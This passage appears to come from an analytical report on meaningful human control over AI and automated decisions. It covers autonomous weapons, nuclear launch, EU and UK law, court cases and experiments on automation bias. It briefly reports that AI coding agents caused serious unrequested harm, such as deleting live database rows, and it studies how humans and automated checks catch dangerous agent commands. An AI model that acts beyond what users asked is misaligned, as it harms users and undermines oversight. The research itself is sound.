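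Supporters of a treaty usually prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 popularised it from 2013, and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses it in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). States have not agreed on a definition. The word "control" suggests that someone can still affect the attack after launch, or has at least limited it tightly enough to predict what the weapon will hit, whereas a commander's "judgment" can end at launch.

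Suppose a commander checks that there are no civilians in a valley, then sends a drone to destroy tanks there within the next 20 minutes. The commander could be said to exercise both judgement and meaningful control, even if nobody approves the individual strikes. If the drone instead searches a whole province for a week, the commander's information about civilians will soon be out of date. The commander did exercise judgement at the start, but it would be difficult to argue that anyone still has meaningful control.

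### What humanitarian law already requires

International humanitarian law, which governs how people fight wars, has no rule that a person must approve each strike. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must take feasible precautions, such as verifying targets, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds most countries, also requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful.

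These duties fall on people. The protocol's rules on precautions, for instance, apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander therefore can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the weapon selected the target. But states disagree about what the duties require. On one reading, a commander can meet them before launch by choosing a reliable weapon and a suitable place to use it. On a stricter reading, weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires a person who knows the circumstances of the particular attack, which would rule out the week-long search.

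The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to reconcile with full autonomy. If a school bus enters the valley after launch, a pilot who sees it must call off the attack. If nobody is watching and the drone can't recognise a bus, nobody can comply. Whether that breaks the law depends on whether it was feasible to keep someone watching, which can be difficult when an enemy jams the drone's signals.

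### Nuclear launch

States have gone further on nuclear weapons, though mostly through political statements. In 2022, the United States, the UK and France each committed to keeping human control over decisions to use them. The US commitment, made in the Biden administration's *Nuclear Posture Review*, was to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress passed a defence law making it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such decisions.

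Russia has not joined these statements. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, a small crew had to take the final step, so it probably kept a person in the loop.

None of these commitments bans AI from the early-warning systems that detect an attack. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning, and much of what they know would come from automated analysis. The president would still make the decision, as the commitments require, but based on information that neither they nor their advisers had time to check. The US promise addresses this problem more directly than the agreement with China because it also covers "informing" the decision, while the agreement refers only to the decision itself.

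### The UN talks in November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument". States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

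Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. They and their supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporting states. Jurist describes that count as including states that are merely open to negotiating, so it slightly overstates how united they are.

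The opponents include some of the largest arms producers. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law covers the technology and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) also lists Israel among the opponents and reports that Russia's procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

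Russia's legal argument is stronger than its critics sometimes admit, because the duties to distinguish, weigh and take precautions apply to autonomous weapons. But it leaves open what those duties require of someone who launches a weapon and stops watching, which a treaty could specify. A state that believes existing law is adequate could accept a treaty that spells it out, unless it expects the treaty to prohibit something it wants to do.

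The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated elsewhere in 1997 and 2008 and got strong treaties. The United States and Russia joined neither, and they probably wouldn't join a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way.

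### The Pentagon and Anthropic

With no treaty, some of the limits on military AI have come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

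Anthropic challenged the designation, which Hegseth had made under two laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on the two versions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic says AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

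In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full appeals court to rehear Anthropic's case. Even a final ruling may barely address human control, because the dispute is about whether the government may exclude a supplier. The phrase "any lawful use" matters more because no US law generally bans autonomous weapons, which leaves the limits to humanitarian law and a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, since the military can buy from a competitor.

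The department is expanding its use of autonomous systems. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the 30 September announcement of an Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to keep military purchasing in step with technology. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Commanders will have to judge what is "appropriate" much more often as the department buys these systems faster, though faster buying doesn't change who may decide to fire them.

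### Discretion and force in the state's name

A tax official who cancels interest, a judge who sentences a defendant and a commander who orders a strike all act for the state by choosing among outcomes the law permits or by using force. A private company can also ruin someone's finances, but it can't claim to act for the public. The notice in *Groves* involved no force and almost no choice, which helps explain why Parliament could let a computer issue it with so little opposition.

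The reservations also differ in how easily a government can remove them. The UK used one section of a finance act to let computers do a tax officer's work. Letting software decide criminal trials would require a constitutional amendment in many countries. The US requirement of human judgement for conventional weapons is in a directive that the Pentagon can change by itself.

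## What the human must know and be able to do

A law that requires a human decision achieves little if a signature satisfies it. The UK Parliament's human rights committee concluded in September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Crick (2026) quotes this finding in *Human rights in the loop* and explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

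The finding is not binding. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, and the government had two months to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government made no commitments by the deadline.

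Existing law already contains most of the conditions for a real review, but in several different places:

| What the reviewer needs | Where the law asks for it |
|---|---|
| Information about the case | European guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR; the duty of inquiry in English public law |
| Understanding of the system's limits | Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act |
| Time | No express minimum, though the AI Act requires oversight to be effective |
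| Independence from the output | The AI Act's provision on automation bias; the guidelines on Article 22 |
| Authority to change the result | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act; the guidelines on Article 22 |
| A record of the review | The GDPR's accountability principle; in part, the AI Act's rules on logs |

Under the European guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

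The EDPS warns that people with the authority to override a system may not dare to use it, in case the system later turns out to have been right. In 2019, the UK regulator advised that reviewers should be confident that they won't be penalised for an override, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Sometimes people have no such authority. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

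### The UK regulator's draft guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published the most practical list of conditions. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
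- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these conditions for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

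The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human "involvement", which comes before a decision takes effect, from human "intervention", a review that the affected person requests afterwards. The organisation normally has a month to act on a request for intervention, and can take two more if the case is complex. If software closes a courier's account, the courier could therefore wait three months for a person to review the decision.

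The ICO has also examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most of the employers believed that a hiring manager made the decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence often suggested otherwise. In its case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks to reject each candidate.

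A single hiring round can therefore include both human-reviewed and automated decisions. The successful candidate may have had a careful human review while the rejected candidates, who needed it most, had none. The employer can either review every candidate properly or accept that the rejections are automated and provide the safeguards UK law then requires.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes this guidance as a draft for consultation, updated on 31 March 2026, which will inform a later statutory code. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

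### Article 14 of the AI Act, item by item

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. It doesn't require a person to approve every output, so the overseer may be in the loop or on the loop.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends whether to grant or refuse each claim. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the caseworker who oversees it to do five things:

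1. **Understand** what the system can and can't do, well enough to notice when it goes wrong. If the provider tested it mainly on people with steady wages, the caseworker needs to know that it may be unreliable for seasonal workers.
2. **Stay aware of automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.
3. **Interpret** the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean that officials refused 80% of similar claims in the past, which is not the same as an 80% chance that this claim is invalid.
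4. **Disregard** the output, by overriding it, reversing it or choosing not to use the system in a particular case.
5. **Stop** the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. Here, a safe halt might mean that new recommendations stop while existing payments continue.

The legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto object in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the overseer. The objection is strongest for the first and third items, since even specialists can struggle to explain what a trained model is doing. The words "appropriate and proportionate" soften the demand a little. An office can also divide the work, with an engineer watching for faults while the caseworker judges claims, but the caseworker still has to know enough to doubt a plausible recommendation.

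Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a police database. The user may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the most likely uses.

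The word "separately" matters. If each person catches 80% of false matches and they work independently, 4% get past both. If the second person sees the first one's approval and follows it, 20% get through. The Act's preamble allows the system's logs to record the two confirmations automatically, but those records wouldn't show whether both people had examined the match.

### What the deployer has to provide

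A provider can build an override button, but it can't give the caseworker a manageable workload or a manager who tolerates disagreement. Article 26 deals with the deployer, in this case the benefits office. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
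- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and report the problem if it may pose a serious risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell people that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

The article does not limit how many cases one person may oversee. The phrase "necessary support" is the most promising basis for arguing that an overseer had too little time. The logging duty is also weaker than it looks, because a log can show what the system recommended without showing why the caseworker agreed.

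Neither article applies yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, machinery and toys (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

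Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a decision can satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still count as solely automated under the GDPR. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how strongly a lender relied on a credit score in practice. A bank could train its clerks, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button, and its decisions could still count as solely automated if the clerks refused every applicant with a low score.

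### An official's duty to ask about the machine

In the UK, the safeguards for automated decisions may not apply if an official gives the case real attention, even if an AI recommendation heavily influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of public law still protects the person affected. The rule comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, a case about schools reported in 1977.

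A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives. It had little time to select pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without their cooperation.

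Huq argues that officials who rely on AI must inquire into the system as well as the case. How much they must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the output. For example, an official who refuses licences mainly because of a risk score should know whether anyone has tested the score on similar applicants. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns in *AI in local decision making* that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the key inputs came from or how good they were.

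The duty is fairly easy to satisfy. In a 2014 case about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority itself decides how far to inquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. An official who had read a short but competent test report would probably satisfy the duty, while one who never asked whether any tests existed would be more open to legal challenge. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is strict enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because when an official relies heavily on a system, its reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

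English judges have already come close to Huq's position through equality law. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. Officers reviewed each match before acting, but the court didn't accept this as a substitute for checking the software. That makes sense, because an officer who sees one match at a time can't notice that the software makes more mistakes with one group than another.

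### The Uber and Ola rulings in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud wanted an explanation, which the GDPR guaranteed them only if the decisions to deactivate them were solely automated.

Uber answered that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that specialist staff then investigated, two of whom had to agree before it permanently deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the Court of Appeal wasn't convinced that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. It pointed out that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and that nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers before the decision.

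Under the six conditions, Uber's process was strong on authority, since the staff could apparently decline to deactivate an account. It was weaker on information, because the staff didn't hear from the driver. An odd route or a cluster of cancelled rides may look like fraud in the data but have an innocent explanation that only the driver can give. The staff's understanding of the software and their independence from it were unproven. Having two reviewers didn't help Uber, because the court was interested in what the reviewers did rather than how many there were.

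Uber had to prove that its staff had studied each case carefully, and it couldn't. The ruling doesn't establish that they were careless. An organisation that keeps no record of its reviews may lose even if its reviewers did good work.

The 2023 Uber ruling is a better guide to what makes a review inadequate than the Ola case or the Dutch regulator's 2026 fine against Uber, because those concerned decisions with less human involvement. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how its software allocated rides and deducted money from drivers for rides it had classed as invalid. The regulator found no human involvement in the decisions it fined Uber for.

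### Four hundred files a day

Suppose the caseworker at the benefits office has to review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, the caseworker would have only 72 seconds for each file. That is very little time, though it is 60 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on the average claim rejection.

Some of the conditions add no time to deciding a case. The office can train the caseworker in the software's limits beforehand and grant them authority to override it. The computer can record who decided what and when.

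The information requirement is much harder to meet. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the caseworker can read roughly 290 words in 72 seconds, which is less than a full page, leaving no time to think. A 12-minute witness interview, one way to corroborate a dismissal under California's SB 947, would take as long as the time allowed for ten files. The caseworker's judgment also becomes less independent, because someone who can't read the file has little basis for questioning the recommendation. Writing even two sentences of reasons might take half the available time.

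Seventy-two seconds could be enough for a very simple decision. In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. A manager might check a short list of arrival times in a minute, but a benefit claim with payslips, a tenancy agreement and a doctor's letter would take longer to review.

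The caseworker could spend ten seconds on each of 380 files, which would leave almost 21 minutes for each of the other 20. This may well be the best use of the day, but under the ICO's draft guidance the 380 decisions would count as solely automated. If the software picks the 20 files that look doubtful, it also determines who gets a human decision.

It would be more honest to let the software openly grant straightforward claims and send every proposed refusal to the caseworker. If it proposed 50 refusals a day, the caseworker would have 9.6 minutes for each. The office would then need a legal basis for automating the other 350 decisions, and would have to provide the safeguards for them too, since a claimant may want to contest a grant that is too small. If the law requires a person to decide all 400 claims, and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the office needs 17 caseworkers. Training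 and better screens can reduce the time per file somewhat, but not enough for one caseworker to review all 400 properly.

### Can anyone enforce a duty to be aware?

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that regulators can enforce the AI Act's provision on automation bias. Awareness of the bias is a state of mind, and the provision requires only that the provider enable it. A provider might therefore add a line to the manual saying that people tend to trust computers too much, and think that it has complied. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but they accept that proving a breach would be difficult.

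Automation bias is hard to identify from a single mistake. A caseworker who wrongly approves a refusal may have deferred to the software, misread a payslip or misunderstood the law. Researchers usually need to examine many decisions, and often to run an experiment, to detect automation bias.

It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness, and EU discrimination law doesn't rely on a fixed percentage. If the overseer lets the result stand, it is hard to tell whether that was bias or judgement.

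The Act also places the explicit duty on the provider alone, although it should fall at least partly on the deployer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and whether anyone is accountable for the outcome, all of which affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think that courts could read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26, but its text doesn't mention the bias. Neither duty applies to certain supporting systems that the provider itself assesses as not high-risk. This exemption rests partly on the assumption that a person will properly review the output, which doesn't hold if that person tends to defer to the software.

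One proposal is to assess the overseer's working conditions and performance instead of trying to infer what the overseer was thinking. Experts could examine what the deployer told its staff and check the time stamps on their decisions. If a benefits office's log shows 400 approvals at 72-second intervals, a regulator can ask how the caseworker had time to read the files. Short intervals are stronger evidence against the office than long ones are in its favour, because a caseworker may have left a file open over lunch.

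Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", though they expect little willingness to require such an expensive measure for every high-risk system. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, or include a checklist of causes and remedies.

A simple test might cost less than they fear. The benefits office could add a few invented files to the caseworker's queue each day, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a correct one, and count how many of each the caseworker overrides. The test needs both kinds because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch all the errors but make the software pointless. Laux and Ruschemeier worry about this kind of overcorrection, since a provider could meet its duty by making overseers distrust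 everything. The invented files would have to arrive during a normal day with a normal caseload, because otherwise the caseworker would be more attentive than when handling real claims.

This works well for clear errors where the office knows the right answer, such as a benefit calculated from the wrong month's income, but poorly for discretionary decisions, on which conscientious caseworkers may disagree. For those, the office can ask a second person to decide a sample of real files without seeing the recommendation, then compare the results. If decisions made with the software on screen are consistently closer to its recommendations than the second person's are, the software is influencing the caseworkers, though the comparison doesn't show whether their decisions are better or worse as a result.

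## What experiments show about human reviewers

Laws that require a person to review a machine's output assume the person will notice when the output is wrong. Researchers can test this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The results range from very poor to good, depending largely on what reviewers look at and whether they have information the machine doesn't.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

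In the most direct test of permission prompts, an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A research vendor had hired them for a coding study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

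The automated check that has since replaced most of these prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their review would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6%.

Fatigue or habit is the most likely explanation for the fall in refusals over a session, from about 17% to about 5%. The automated check did equally well throughout, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

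The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and its report doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers or the check refused. That matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%.

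Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

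### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is worrying mainly because the experiment shows that people approve dangerous commands almost as readily as safe ones. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe.

Prompts can also lead people to give up reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

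Users are much more critical of Claude's plans, rejecting 39% of them. A plan states in ordinary language what the agent intends to do and why, and users usually know what they wanted. A single command may be hard to judge without knowing what came before it, and reviewing it interrupts people who are thinking about something else. This suggests asking people to review a task's purpose and scope, and any step that is hard to undo, while leaving routine commands to software.

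The rejection rate is weak evidence that people catch dangerous plans, because Anthropic's figures don't show whether users would notice a harmful step in the middle of a long plan. The agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and planning the task with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the results. But they found the agent's code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

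### What Green found, and the evidence from bail

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest demanded "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that the evidence supported none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

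Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. In other studies, training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not eliminate automation bias. Explaining an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more, even when it was wrong.

US judges often departed from the risk scores used in bail decisions, frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a Kentucky bail reform that set a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges' discretion added bias to the decisions, because they were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white.

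Green also argued that requiring human review can make matters worse by reassuring the public about a faulty algorithm and shifting the blame for its errors to junior staff. He proposed that public bodies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

Much of the evidence since then supports Green's doubts, but some field experiments have found that professionals can use algorithms well.

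### Hiring and lending

In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Without AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that participants with a biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

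The participants had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so the recommendation could easily sway their choice. A manager who interviews candidates and has to work with the person hired might resist the recommendation more.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done more sums or repaid more.

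One group decided alone. Another used a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. A third used a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told those using an AI which kind they had, and that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Those deciding alone favoured women, while those using the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices.

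The deciders often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their choices still shifted in the direction of the AI's bias, so frequent disagreement is poor evidence that reviewers are removing a system's bias. Regulators may, however, treat constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated.

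The study's sums and small payments are very different from an actual job or loan. The generic AI was also somewhat better at predicting performance, which gave the decision-makers a financial reason to follow it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy design team, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Admissions and child protection

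Lee and colleagues found much less influence in a field experiment at a selective US university. Admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications alongside a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the chance of admission. The researchers had built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which score the officers saw. On average, a more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

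The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background. The result shows that a score doesn't always determine an expert's decision. It doesn't show that the officers recognised bad scores, because they may have given all the scores little weight. In that case, they would have avoided the models' mistakes but also gained little from the models' correct predictions.

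*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence that people and an algorithm can improve decisions together. The randomised trial covered 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in one US county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that a child would be taken into foster care.

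Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that because the tool summarised risk from past records, they were free to discuss the new allegation and what had changed in the family. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases.

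Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone. They couldn't test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide would have been neither lawful nor practical. The tool provided a score and left the decision to the team, so the trial is better evidence for giving experts advice than for asking them to approve a machine's decisions.

Lee and colleagues describe two other child protection studies with similar results. In one, staff who took calls about children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used their own judgement alongside an algorithm. They reduced the gap between Black and white children in the rate of cases sent for investigation to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. In the other, hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's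 approval to override it.

The child protection workers all had information that the algorithm lacked. A tester who sees only the text of a command, or a participant choosing between equally qualified candidates, has much less information to check the machine's output against.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical knowledge only partly protects reviewers against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

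| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group misread over half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so the study measures how readily doctors defer to what they think is AI, not how often an actual product errs.

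*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's recommendations were error-free, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

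The doctors whose AI recommendations included errors scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The sample was small. Because the trial had no group without AI, it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without the recommendations, but it does show that they could still be misled after 20 hours of training.

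Doctors also sometimes fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

### Compared with the machine alone

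An algorithm can improve people's performance on a task and still perform better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped when the people alone were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was better.

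Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of them from the earlier set. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, which means a typical person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 analysis.

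An invented example shows how a reviewer can reduce accuracy. Suppose software decides 95 of 100 claims correctly, and a reviewer overturns two wrong decisions and eight right ones. Only 89 decisions are now correct, although the reviewer caught two of the five errors, which may look like successful oversight.

These averages are only a rough guide to legal review. They cover tasks as different as diagnosis and creative writing, and few of the experiments tested the AI alone. An office also may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better at a particular kind of case. AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

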